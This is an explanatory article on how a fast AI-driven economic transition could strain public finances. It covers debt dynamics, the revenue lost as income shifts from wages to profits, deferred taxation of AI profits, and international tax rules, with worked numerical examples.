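# Government Debt and Fiscal Fragility During a Rapid AI Transition

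## Why could an AI boom strain a government's finances?

A government's finances are fragile when a moderate loss of revenue or a moderate rise in interest rates would make its debt grow faster than it can raise taxes or cut spending. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause both. Most governments depend heavily on taxes on paid work, namely income tax on wages and the payroll taxes that employers and employees pay toward pensions and health care. If AI takes over much of that work within a few years, those taxes may shrink before governments collect much from the profits and growth that AI brings. The shortfall until then is the revenue gap.

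Economists disagree about how much damage such a gap would do. In several leading budget models, AI growth lowers government debt even when many people lose their jobs. Both sides use the same arithmetic and disagree mostly about which numbers to put into it.

### How governments borrow

A government borrows mainly by selling bonds, which are promises to repay a fixed sum on a fixed date, usually with interest along the way. Sovereign debt is what a national government owes to its bondholders and other lenders. Investors trade the bonds after the first sale, and a bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. A change in yields changes the interest the government will pay on new bonds, but not on bonds it has already issued.

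When a government bond matures, the treasury usually sells a new one to repay the holder, which is known as rolling over the debt. A government's gross financing need for a year is its deficit plus all the debt that falls due. Among the Group of Seven rich democracies (the G7) and Spain, nearly 30% of debt now matures within a year, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026).

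Suppose a government's debt equals one year of the country's output (its gross domestic product, or GDP). If 30% of the debt matures this year and the deficit is 5% of GDP, the treasury has to sell bonds worth 35% of GDP. If yields have risen by one percentage point, the annual interest bill goes up by about 0.35% of GDP at first, then keeps rising toward 1% of GDP as the older, lower-yield bonds mature and are replaced.

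That delay now hurts most treasuries. The average 10-year yield in the G7 rose by more than 110 basis points between February and September 2026. In *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, IMF economists Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) project that the average interest cost of government financing will rise from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% by 2031. They add that several advanced economies are refinancing at shorter maturities, so higher rates affect their budgets sooner.

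The primary balance is government revenue minus spending, excluding interest on debt. Economists use it to separate the cost of past borrowing from the current year's choices. In fiscal year 2026, the US federal government collected $5.4 trillion and spent $7.4 trillion, including $1.05 trillion in net interest, according to *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (Ma, 2026). The deficit was $1.99 trillion (*U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Subtracting the interest leaves a primary deficit of about $0.94 trillion, or roughly 3% of GDP, so the government would have had to borrow even if it had owed no interest on past debt.

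### The debt equation

A debt of a given size weighs less on a large economy than on a small one, because the large economy yields more tax. Economists therefore track the ratio of debt to GDP. From one year to the next it changes approximately as follows:

**change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × debt ratio − primary balance**

Here r is the average interest rate on government debt and g is the growth rate of the economy, with inflation either included in both or excluded from both. When the primary balance is zero, r minus g determines whether existing debt grows or shrinks relative to the economy.

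Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and its government owes the same amount, so debt is 100% of GDP. Interest averages 5% and the economy grows by 4%. Over the year, interest comes to $50 billion and GDP rises to $1,040 billion. If revenue exactly covers spending before interest, the government borrows the whole $50 billion and the ratio rises to 1,050/1,040, or about 101%. To hold the ratio at 100%, the government can let its debt grow only to $1,040 billion, so it must pay the other $10 billion of interest out of a primary surplus. That surplus is about 1% of GDP, as in the equation: (5% − 4%) × 100% = 1%.

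If the interest rate were 4% instead, a primary balance of zero would be enough to keep the debt ratio steady. At 3%, the government could run a primary deficit of 1% of GDP every year with the same result. Conversely, when interest is higher, governments need "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt," as Rodrigo Valdes, who heads the IMF's fiscal department, said in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026).

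The amount of debt multiplies the effect of r minus g, whether r is above or below g. In the example, a government that owed 200% of GDP would need a surplus of 2%. Debt can also push up r itself. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, assumes that each percentage point added to the federal debt ratio raises long-term interest rates by 2 basis points. *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, cites that rule and warns of a spiral in which debt raises r and the higher r then applies to a larger debt.

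The equation is crude, but its results come close to official projections. The CBO's February forecast, *By the Numbers* (2026), puts the US primary deficit at between 2% and 3% of GDP in 2026, 2027 and 2036. American growth is still slightly above the average interest rate, though the Center for American Progress calculates from CBO figures that interest will overtake it within three years. Because r and g are so close, the first term is nearly zero, and the debt ratio should rise each year by about the size of the primary deficit. The CBO projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 100.6% of GDP in 2026 to 120.2% in 2036, about two percentage points a year.

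### Where public debt stands in 2026

World public debt is on course to pass 100% of world GDP by 2030, a level last reached just after the Second World War, according to Dabla-Norris and Valdes, writing alongside the IMF's October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor*. They put the world's primary deficit at 3.3% of GDP in 2026. A deficit of about 2.6% would hold the debt ratio steady this year. The world as a whole can run a primary deficit without raising the ratio because growth still exceeds the average interest rate, though only by a slim margin. In a number of countries, the interest rate on debt now exceeds expected growth, according to IMF findings reported by AsiaOne.

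The IMF's April *Fiscal Monitor* breaks the debt down by country. The figures below cover all levels of government, and those for 2026 and 2031 are projections. The last column shows the overall balance, including interest.

| | Debt 2019 (% of GDP) | Debt 2026 | Debt 2031 | Overall balance 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 82.1 | 95.3 | 102.3 | −5.2 |
| United States | 108.8 | 125.8 | 142.1 | −7.5 |
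| China | 59.8 | 106.9 | 126.8 | −8.2 |
| Japan | 206.3 | 204.4 | 192.8 | −2.0 |
| Germany | 58.7 | 64.6 | 73.7 | −3.8 |
| India | 76.7 | 83.4 | 77.7 | −7.4 |
| United Kingdom | 84.9 | 103.6 | 102.6 | −3.9 |
| France | 98.2 | 118.4 | 120.7 | −4.9 |
| Italy | 133.9 | 138.4 | 136.1 | −2.8 |

(The US figure is higher than the CBO's because the CBO counts only federal debt held by the public.)

Most of the projected rise in world debt comes from the United States and China. Japan's debt ratio, by contrast, is projected to fall by about 14 percentage points between 2025 and 2031, even though its government runs a deficit every year and that deficit doubles to 4% of GDP by 2031. The IMF credits strong nominal growth, meaning growth with inflation included. India's ratio also declines despite deficits of around 7%. People who hope that AI will shrink government debt are hoping for a similar effect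 on a larger scale.

Governments are spending a growing share of their budgets on interest. Worldwide, interest payments rose from 2% of GDP to nearly 3% in four years. In the United States, net interest is 3.3% of GDP, close to the postwar record set in 1991, according to CBO data cited by the Peterson Foundation, a US group that campaigns for lower deficits. In February, the CBO forecast that it would be 4.6% in 2036. Dabla-Norris and Valdes, writing after most of this year's rise in yields, expect US interest payments to reach 5.7% of GDP as early as 2031, about as much as the country will then spend on Social Security, its public pension system. Low-income countries owe less relative to GDP, but interest takes more than 15% of their tax revenue, up from about 9% in the 2010s.

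### What AI can change

AI can affect the debt ratio through revenue and spending, which make up the primary balance, and through the economy's growth rate (g) and the interest rate on government debt (r).

| Term | Pessimistic view | Optimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Falls, as income moves from wages to profits that bear less tax | Rises with output, company profits and better tax collection |
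| Spending | Rises, for unemployment support, retraining and power grids | Falls relative to GDP, as the economy grows and AI makes administration cheaper |
| Growth (g) | Rises a little, or only for a few years | Rises a lot, for many years |
| Interest rate (r) | Rises faster than growth | Rises more slowly than growth |

Both sides agree that an AI boom pushes interest rates up. Companies building data centers compete with governments for the same savings, and investors who expect faster growth want a higher return on bonds. Dabla-Norris and Valdes already list AI-related growth expectations among the forces raising yields in 2026, along with the oil price shock, inflation and heavy government borrowing. A government's borrowing costs can therefore rise before the boom has produced any tax revenue.

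The pessimistic case assumes that AI lowers the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. When a company replaces an employee with software, the tax withheld from that employee's pay stops the same month. The savings may become profit for the company or its AI supplier, or lower prices for customers. In many countries, profit is taxed at a lower effective rate (tax actually paid as a share of income) than wages, and some profit goes untaxed for years or arises abroad. The government can therefore collect a smaller share of GDP even as the economy grows. The CBO forecasts US federal revenue of about 17.5% of GDP, so a hypothetical loss of a tenth of that revenue would widen the primary deficit by about 1.75% of GDP a year.

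Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warned in a February 2026 note that falling taxes on labor could cancel out or outweigh whatever else governments gain in tax from AI, as Bove (2026) reports in *Before AI gains materialize, governments will have to deal with a 'policy tradeoff'*. Moody's also expected the costs to come before the gains. China's state grid companies are starting a 5 trillion yuan expansion for AI and data centers, which Moody's puts at 4% of GDP, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has announced an AI project worth 9% of the country's GDP. Little of this appears in the budget as AI spending, but the state backs the companies and funds that borrow for it. Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF has publicly asked whether current tax and social protection systems are fit for purpose, as the Miami Herald's *The IMF just issued a warning governments did not want to hear* reports. Moody's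 treats a net loss of tax revenue as a possibility, not a forecast, and expects AI to add 1.5% a year to productivity on average across 106 countries and to raise receipts from corporate and wealth taxes.

Optimists point out that faster growth helps to contain the ratio of debt to GDP. When debt is 100% of GDP, one extra percentage point of growth improves the ratio as much as tax rises or spending cuts worth 1% of GDP, provided the interest rate on the debt, r, doesn't change. The effect is twice as large when debt is 200% of GDP, so the most indebted governments have the most to gain from an AI boom, at least in theory. Faster growth also gives governments a larger economy to tax, which replaces some of the lost wage tax revenue.

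The effect on the debt ratio depends on what kind of growth AI brings. In Bove's article, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to add 1.5% to GDP over a decade, while the bank Goldman Sachs thinks it could add up to three percentage points to productivity growth every year. If debt is 100% of GDP and nothing else changes, the equation shows the ratio falling by about 1.5 points in total under the first forecast and by up to about three points a year under the second.

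The Center for American Progress illustrates the difference between a one-time productivity gain and lasting faster growth with a factory where five workers make ten widgets. AI lets them make fifteen, so output per worker rises by half and then levels off. Growth returns to its old rate, and a debt ratio that was rising before starts rising again from a lower point. American productivity growth followed roughly this course with the internet, speeding up in the 1990s, peaking around 2000 and then falling back. The warning is fair, but it assumes that AI improves work only once. If the systems keep getting better, productivity jumps again every few years, and growth stays higher for as long as the improvement continues. Economists mostly forecast between 0.1 and 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year. People in the AI industry forecast far more, largely because they expect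 much more of future systems.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October 2026 that growth helps but "cannot deliver fast enough the necessary adjustments," as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF chief urges the US and other wealthy nations to rein in debt*. She was speaking about American hopes of outgrowing the debt in general, not about AI, and an AI boom on the scale that Goldman Sachs describes would bring much faster growth than the IMF forecasts.

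Still, the order of events matters even if the optimists are right about where things end up. The government in the earlier example has debt at 100% of GDP, interest at 5%, growth at 4% and a primary surplus of 1%. If, for illustration, AI first costs it 3% of GDP a year in lost revenue and extra spending while interest rises to 5.5%, the debt ratio climbs by about 3.5 points a year and reaches almost 111% after three years. If the full boom then raises growth to 6% and taxes on AI profits restore the old surplus, the ratio falls by about 1.5 points a year and takes seven years to get back to 100%. In each of the ten years, the treasury also has to roll over its maturing bonds at whatever yield investors ask.

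## How much revenue is lost when income moves from wages to profits?

When income moves from wages to profits, the government loses the tax on the wages and gains the tax on the profits. The net loss is the amount of income that moves multiplied by the difference between the two tax rates. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Korinek and Lockwood write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that labor income is also these countries' main source of tax revenue.

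The share of US federal revenue that comes from labor depends on which taxes are counted as taxes on labor. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) count all individual income and payroll taxes, which together made up 84% of federal revenue in 2024. That overstates labor's share, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and small-business profits. A later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026), attributes about two thirds of federal revenue to taxes on labor. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the share at about three quarters.

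Income tax and national insurance (a payroll tax) brought in 42% of Britain's tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Britain also has a value-added tax, a broad consumption tax that many advanced countries levy but the United States does not. Shoppers pay it whether their money came from a salary or dividends, so it partly protects government revenue when wages shrink.

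### Tax rates on wages and profits

An average American earner pays about 17% of gross pay in income tax, according to a ten-year average used in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Payroll taxes take another 15.3% for most workers, half of it from the employer. Together they come to about 30% of what the employer spends on the worker.

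On paper, profits are taxed at least as heavily as wages. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists federal rates of 37% at the top for wages, 21% for company profits and 23.8% at the top for long-term capital gains. A company that earns $100 pays $21 in corporate tax. If a shareholder in the top bracket takes the remaining $79 as a long-term capital gain, the government collects up to another $19, for a total of nearly $40.

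But a large part of American profit is never subject to both taxes. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which have tax protections that ordinary shareholders lack, own much of the country's capital. Other shareholders owe nothing on a gain until they sell. Companies deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit, and some book profits in other countries. The effective rate on capital is therefore well below 40%. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), which models how far taxes on AI profits could pay for a basic income, assumes that the public currently receives 15% of AI capital's revenue.

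The revenue loss also depends on whose wages disappear. Price, Martineau and Wenger expect AI to affect highly paid workers most, such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. These workers pay a higher rate of income tax than the average earner, so the Treasury loses more for every dollar of their pay that turns into profit.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, though the tax rates are close to the American ones above. A government taxes labor income at 30% and capital income at 15%, and the labor share is 60%. Labor taxes then raise 18% of GDP and capital taxes 6%, for a total of 24%.

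If the labor share falls to 55%, taxes on labor bring in 16.5% of GDP and taxes on capital 6.75%, so revenue drops to 23.25%. The general formula is:

**revenue (% of GDP) = capital tax rate + (labor tax rate − capital tax rate) × labor share**

Since the two rates are 15 points apart, every percentage point that leaves the labor share costs the government 0.15% of GDP.

GDP has to grow by about 3.2% to bring revenue back to the old amount (24 divided by 23.25 is 1.032). Many economies grow that much in a year or two, but spending usually grows as well. Suppose the budget was balanced at the start, with GDP at $1,000 billion and both revenue and spending at $240 billion. After the growth, GDP is $1,032 billion and revenue is $240 billion again. If spending has kept pace with GDP, it is now about $248 billion, and the government has a deficit of 0.75% of GDP. The deficit will stay at that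 percentage as long as spending keeps pace with GDP and the labor share stays at 55%.

Growth still helps with existing debt. If the government owes 100% of GDP, a one-time gain of 3.2% in output lowers the debt ratio to about 97%. Shortfalls of 0.75% of GDP a year would use up that improvement in roughly four years, unless AI kept growth permanently higher.

The effect on the budget therefore depends heavily on whether spending grows with GDP. In the United States, discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year, has shown no trend as a share of GDP for at least three decades, and neither has spending on many benefit programs, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. If Congress keeps to that pattern, which it doesn't have to, faster productivity growth will improve the budget less than people commonly expect. Some costs follow wages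 instead of GDP. New retirees' Social Security pensions, for example, rise with average wages, so they would grow more slowly than GDP if the economy's gains went mostly to shareholders.

The choice about spending matters even more when growth is very fast. In September 2026, economists at the AI company Anthropic published a set of scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme one, American GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, while the labor share falls from 60% to 45.2%. Total labor income is almost unchanged, because 45% of an economy that is a third larger is about 60% of the old one. In a blog post, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok stresses that labor income doesn't have to fall when the labor share does.

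At the illustration's tax rates, the government in that scenario collects as much from labor as it would have without AI and about 80% more from capital. Total revenue is a fifth higher, but it falls from 24% to 21.8% of GDP. The government would run a surplus of about 3.7% of GDP if it had kept spending on the old path, but a deficit of 2.2% if it had let spending grow with the economy.

Revenue from wage taxes could fall even if total labor income stayed the same. In Anthropic's model, AI lowers wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and some of those workers have to find work in occupations such as construction. If income shifts from well-paid jobs to lower-paid ones, a progressive income tax collects less from the same total.

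The Budget Lab at Yale University has estimated how growth and a shift of income from labor to capital would together affect federal revenue under the actual tax code. In May 2026 the group warned that AI's productivity gains could reduce revenue because the government taxes capital more lightly than labor, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its July modeling, which Axios covered, was more favorable. With GDP growing 3.3% a year and the labor share falling, revenue in 2030 was $216 billion higher than in the baseline, a gain equal to only about a tenth of the deficit that the Congressional Budget Office expects for that year. With only a slow boost to growth, revenue hardly changed.

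### Four scenarios for displaced workers and AI prices

The example so far has assumed that owners of capital gain whatever workers lose. Price and Suresh drop that assumption and consider four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI suppliers charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They apply these scenarios to a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces all human labor and to a transition in which it displaces 10% of the workforce. The transition is the more useful case for the next decade or so. Price, Martineau and Wenger cite an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years.

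Price and Suresh conclude that even if displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to that of a recession. If the workers don't find jobs, they will spend less, because most households pay for what they buy out of wages. Lower spending hurts other businesses, which reduces federal and state revenue further.

When a few monopolists own the AI systems, most of the pay that workers lose becomes business profit. The government recovers some of the lost wage tax through the corporate tax, but far from all of it. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

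If AI is available to everyone at about the cost of running it, there may be little extra profit to tax. A company that charges a large markup for legal paperwork, for example, loses its customers to a competitor using the same AI, so the savings go to customers as lower prices. Existing companies may also earn less profit than before and pay less corporate tax. Price and Suresh warn that broad price declines could shrink GDP in dollars, and federal revenue with it, even if the economy produces as much as before.

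The invented economy above shows how the two questions interact. Its figures are not RAND's estimates. GDP is again $1,000 billion, with $600 billion in wages and $400 billion in capital income. AI takes over work that earned 10% of all wages, or $60 billion, and for simplicity costs nothing to run. The table compares revenue once the economy has settled with the original $240 billion.

| | AI sold at a monopoly price | AI sold at cost |
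|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find jobs at equal pay | $249 billion (+9) | $240 billion (0) |
| Displaced workers find no new jobs | $231 billion (−9) | $222 billion (−18) |

With monopoly pricing and no new jobs, the government loses $18 billion in tax on wages and collects $9 billion on the new profits. If AI sells at cost, the government doesn't collect the $9 billion, because the $60 billion goes to customers through lower prices. If all the displaced workers find jobs at their old pay, wage taxes recover in full and any tax on AI profits is additional revenue. The table leaves out the period when people are between jobs, when the recession-like shock would occur.

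In this example, job losses affect tax revenue twice as much as pricing does because the tax rate on labor is twice the rate on capital. The revenue loss also depends on which workers lose their jobs. If their wages had been taxed at 40% instead of 30%, the loss with monopoly pricing would be $15 billion instead of $9 billion.

Competitive pricing also raises the ratio of debt to GDP. When AI sells at cost and displaced workers find no jobs, GDP in dollars falls from $1,000 billion to $940 billion, although the economy makes just as many goods and services. A government that owed $1,000 billion still owes that amount, so its debt ratio rises from 100% to 106% before it borrows any more.

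This result depends heavily on prices falling, which central banks try to prevent. If they kept the general price level steady, GDP would stay at $1,000 billion. Cheap AI would then raise incomes, including the wages of people who still had jobs, and the government would tax those wages at 30%. Revenue would be about $236 billion, more than under monopoly pricing without new jobs. Cheap AI is therefore the worse outcome for the treasury only if it brings deflation or, as Price and Suresh fear, wipes out much of the profit that companies make today.

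The basic-income study mentioned earlier, *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, examines how productive AI must become before the public's share of its profits could finance a basic income. It finds that stronger competition raises this threshold significantly, while monopolies and concentrated markets lower it because they leave more profit to tax. Competition may well benefit buyers, but it would reduce revenue for a government that relies on taxing AI profits.

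The loss of highly paid jobs is one of the main reasons RAND is pessimistic, yet World Commerce Review expects rising inequality to increase federal revenue if Congress leaves tax and spending policies alone. The two views are compatible because the effect on revenue depends on how income reaches the top. If AI moves pay from ordinary office workers to a few star engineers, the government taxes the same dollars at a higher rate. But it collects much less if AI turns a lawyer's salary into profits that belong to a university endowment. World Commerce Review adds that greater inequality could create demand for more redistribution, which would use some of the extra revenue.

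### How far would the labor share have to fall?

ITIF considers the fear of a shrinking tax base overstated. Its May 2026 calculation starts from US tax revenue of about $4.7 trillion and a labor share of 57%. A year of ordinary growth raises revenue to about $4.9 trillion if the labor share stays the same. The labor share would have to drop to about 52% within that year to bring revenue back below $4.7 trillion. According to ITIF, it fell by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

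Even after such a drop, growth would lift revenue above its starting level in the second year, unless the labor share fell again to about 47%. Revenue would stay below its starting level for ten years only if the labor share fell to roughly 21%, which ITIF considers close to implausible.

ITIF's calculation holds up, partly because two simplifications roughly cancel out. Its 17% tax rate on labor links to an OECD income tax series, so it appears to exclude payroll taxes. Leaving them out understates the revenue lost when wages fall. The calculation also counts no tax on the profits that replace those wages, which overstates the loss. If labor is taxed at 30% and capital at 15%, the government loses 15 cents for every dollar that moves from wages to profits, close to the 17 cents in ITIF's model.

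A bigger problem is that ITIF compares revenue with the previous year's in dollars, without adjusting for inflation. Its results depend on GDP growing by a little over 4% a year, which is roughly the American rate before adjusting for inflation. About half of that growth is higher prices, which the government has to pay too. With real growth of around 2%, a fall in the labor share to about 55% would be enough to reduce what the government's revenue can buy.

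If spending grows with GDP, any fall in the labor share worsens the budget. At ITIF's threshold, the labor share is five points lower and the tax rate is 17%, so the government loses revenue equal to 0.85% of GDP a year. That would increase the current US primary deficit, about 3% of GDP, by more than a quarter.

ITIF's other assumption, that displaced workers find new jobs, has historical support. The US labor share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet spread. Workers who lost jobs to automation often moved into other occupations, including ones the new technology had created. If that happens again at similar pay, there is no lasting loss of revenue in the illustration above either.

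The historical record is less useful if AI can do the new jobs too. Korinek and Lockwood consider machines that can perform nearly all economically valuable work. A new occupation would then create demand for more machines rather than workers, and there would be no obvious reason for the labor share to recover. ITIF's argument works best for automation that stops well short of that level.

The pace of displacement partly supports ITIF. If AI took over 15% of working hours in 15 years, the upper end of the estimate that Price, Martineau and Wenger cite, and nobody found new work, the labor share would fall by about 8.5 points at average pay. That's less than 0.6 points a year, so revenue in dollars would continue to rise. But if wages were taxed 15 points more than profits, the government would be losing about 1.3% of GDP a year by year 15. This is an illustration, and the loss would be larger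 if AI mostly replaced highly paid workers. Revenue would fall gradually relative to GDP, and no single year would be bad enough to cross ITIF's threshold.

### The labor share and federal receipts so far

The US labor share is at its lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. It was already at a record low of 53.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then fell to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53.0% in the third. These figures cover businesses outside farming, so they are not directly comparable with ITIF's 57%.

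A drop of 0.8 points in three quarters is far faster than the long-run average, though much slower than five points in a year. At the illustration's tax rates, it would cost the government at most 0.12% of GDP a year, or about $40 billion. The federal deficit in fiscal year 2026 was about fifty times as large. Five more years at the same pace would produce roughly the five-point fall in the illustration.

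It's unclear how much of the decline AI has caused. Inflation can also lower the labor share for a while, since companies often raise prices sooner than pay. In the first quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.1% before adjusting for inflation but fell at a rate of 1.4% after, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Businesses have also used more labor since the end of 2019, even as workers' share of output has shrunk. Later data from the bureau show that hours worked have grown by 0.4% a year over that period and output by 2.7%.

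Federal revenue shows no collapse either. The $5.4 trillion collected in fiscal year 2026 was about 17% of GDP, close to the ten-year average in ITIF's calculation. That total includes corporate taxes and customs duties, so it could hide a modest loss of wage taxes. Withheld income and payroll taxes are a better early indicator. Large employers send them to the Treasury within days of paying their staff, and the Treasury publishes the amounts every business day. A sudden loss of white-collar pay would appear in this daily data long before it affected the annual budget figures.

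## Why might the gains be taxed late, or in another country?

Governments can tax wages almost as soon as employers pay them, but they may wait years for tax on AI profits, because companies can first deduct what they invested and shareholders can put off paying tax on their gains. If a foreign company earns the profit, the government may collect hardly any tax on it.

In the first eight months of fiscal year 2026, the US Treasury received 4% more in taxes withheld from paychecks than a year earlier but 30% less in corporate income tax, according to the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). Corporate tax receipts fell even though corporate income had risen. The CBO attributes the drop to larger deductions for investment, which Congress introduced in 2025 for companies in general, not just for AI.

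### Deductions and losses

Corporate tax applies only to profit, and a growing AI company has large costs to subtract before it has any. When the company pays tax depends on how quickly it may deduct what it spends on equipment. It can deduct the cost gradually over the equipment's useful life (depreciation) or all in the first year (expensing).

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made full expensing permanent for most equipment that companies acquire after January 19, 2025. That includes the chips and servers in a data center, though the owner must still write off the building over 39 years. Companies can also deduct research in the United States, including software development, in the year they pay for it. If deductions exceed income, the company owes no regular corporate tax and carries the loss forward. The loss never expires, but it can offset at most 80% of taxable income in any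 later year. A separate 15% minimum tax on companies with book profits above $1 billion limits some of these savings, although it too allows early deductions for equipment.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on servers that last five years, and earns $4 billion a year from them before counting their cost. Its profit over the five years is $10 billion, so it owes $2.1 billion at the 21% federal rate. The table shows when it pays under the regular corporate tax.

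| Year | Tax if the cost is spread evenly | Tax with expensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 million | $0 |
| 2 | $420 million | $168 million |
| 3 | $420 million | $252 million |
| 4 | $420 million | $840 million |
| 5 | $420 million | $840 million |
| Total | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

With expensing, the Treasury gets only a third as much in the first three years and makes up the difference in the last two. But most AI companies keep buying servers. If this one buys a larger batch every year, each purchase brings a new deduction, and its tax bill stays low relative to its profits until investment levels off.

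### Gains that shareholders haven't sold

When investors expect a company to earn more, its share price rises at once. As long as the owner keeps the shares, the gain is "unrealized" and the United States doesn't tax it. An owner who needs cash can borrow against the shares instead of selling them, and a loan isn't taxable income.

If the owner dies still holding the shares, the heirs can treat their value at that time as the purchase price. This rule, known as step-up in basis, eliminates the income tax on gains made during the owner's lifetime. A founder who sells shares that have risen from almost nothing to $1 billion would owe about $238 million at the top rate of 23.8%. If the founder keeps them until death and the heirs sell at the same price, nobody owes income tax on the gain. The estate may owe estate tax, but only on wealth above $15 million per person, and gifts to charity reduce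 it.

A new tax on AI profits would face similar delays. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on true windfall profits wouldn't discourage investment, but that the current system has trouble capturing them and real revenue may be years away. They would rather Congress strengthened taxes on capital income in general.

### The wait for faster growth

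Faster growth would bring in more revenue from nearly every tax, but that growth may begin years after companies invest in AI. They first have to train staff, reorganize departments and connect AI to their old software. This work costs money immediately and may add little to output until it is complete. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

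AI could spread much faster than electric motors did, because companies can rent it over the internet and use it to do some of the reorganizing it requires. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for output and hours imply that American productivity has grown about 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with about 1.5% over the previous business cycle. It's unclear how much AI has contributed to the increase.

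### When the supplier is foreign

An insurer in a country with no large AI companies might replace claims staff who earned $5 million a year with a foreign AI service that costs $2 million, raising its profit by $3 million. If the government taxes labor at 30% and capital at 15%, it loses $1.5 million in tax on wages and gains $450,000 in tax on the insurer's added profit. If a domestic company had supplied the service and the whole $2 million were profit, the government would have collected another $300,000.

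Tax revenue also depends on the price of the service. If the supplier can charge $4 million, the insurer's profit rises by only $1 million and the government gets $150,000 from it. A foreign AI company that can charge high prices therefore takes income out of the local tax base. Under strong competition, that income would have stayed with local businesses or their customers.

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office. An AI supplier can serve customers without one, from a data center on another continent. Governments with a value-added tax can still tax what households pay for AI services. But businesses usually reclaim the tax on what they buy, so the insurer's payment would raise no revenue directly.

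Buying AI from abroad can still make a country richer. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds that even countries slow to adopt AI gain from cheaper imports of goods and services made with it. The treasury benefits only indirectly, for instance when households spend the resulting savings on other things it taxes.

The supplier's home country may lose revenue as well. An AI company's main assets are software and know-how, and it can transfer the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then collects the license fees. Price and Suresh suggest ending such arrangements to reduce the shock to federal revenue. The United States does tax American companies' foreign profits, but at a reduced rate of about 12.6% before credits for foreign taxes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on electricity or water use could also lead companies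 to run their models where taxes are lower.

Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with AI's economic effects, reports in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* that the largest digital multinationals already pay tax at well below the average rate of 20.2% in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The Trust thinks automation could leave each industry with as few as two to ten dominant companies. Profits would then go mostly to the kind of company that governments already struggle to tax.

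### The minimum tax and digital services taxes

The main international response to profit shifting is an OECD-coordinated 15% minimum tax on multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays less than 15% in some country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

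American companies no longer face most of this system. On January 5, 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with a US parent from top-up taxes that the parent's country or third countries would collect. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, traces the exemption to a G7 deal of June 2025 and says it was granted on the grounds that existing US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits enough. The exemption starts with the 2026 tax year, and the United States was the only country that qualified when EY (2026), an accounting firm, described the rules in January. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, points out that American groups remain subject to the full system for 2024 and 2025. After that, they still owe any domestic top-up taxes.

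Suppose an American AI company books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. If that country has a domestic top-up tax, it can still collect the extra $100 million that would bring the rate to 15%. If it doesn't have one, other countries can no longer collect the money instead. This helps places where technology companies already book their profits, such as Ireland, more than the countries where their customers live.

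Even the full minimum tax would raise little revenue for a country that only buys AI services. When third countries shared the top-up tax, each one's share would depend on the group's employees and physical assets there, not on its sales. The Tax Justice Network (2026), a campaign group, favors a larger change, in which countries would divide a multinational's worldwide profit according to its employees, sales and assets in each. It estimates that this would have raised between $300 billion and more than $500 billion in additional tax. The estimate covers all kinds of multinationals, but it indicates roughly how much revenue depends on where companies book their profits.

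Digital services taxes avoid this problem by taxing revenue from local users, usually at a few percent, whether or not the company reports a local profit. Most cover online advertising, search engines, social networks and marketplaces, so they may not apply to a subscription to an AI model. More than a dozen countries had such a tax in June 2026, when President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes one on American companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals.

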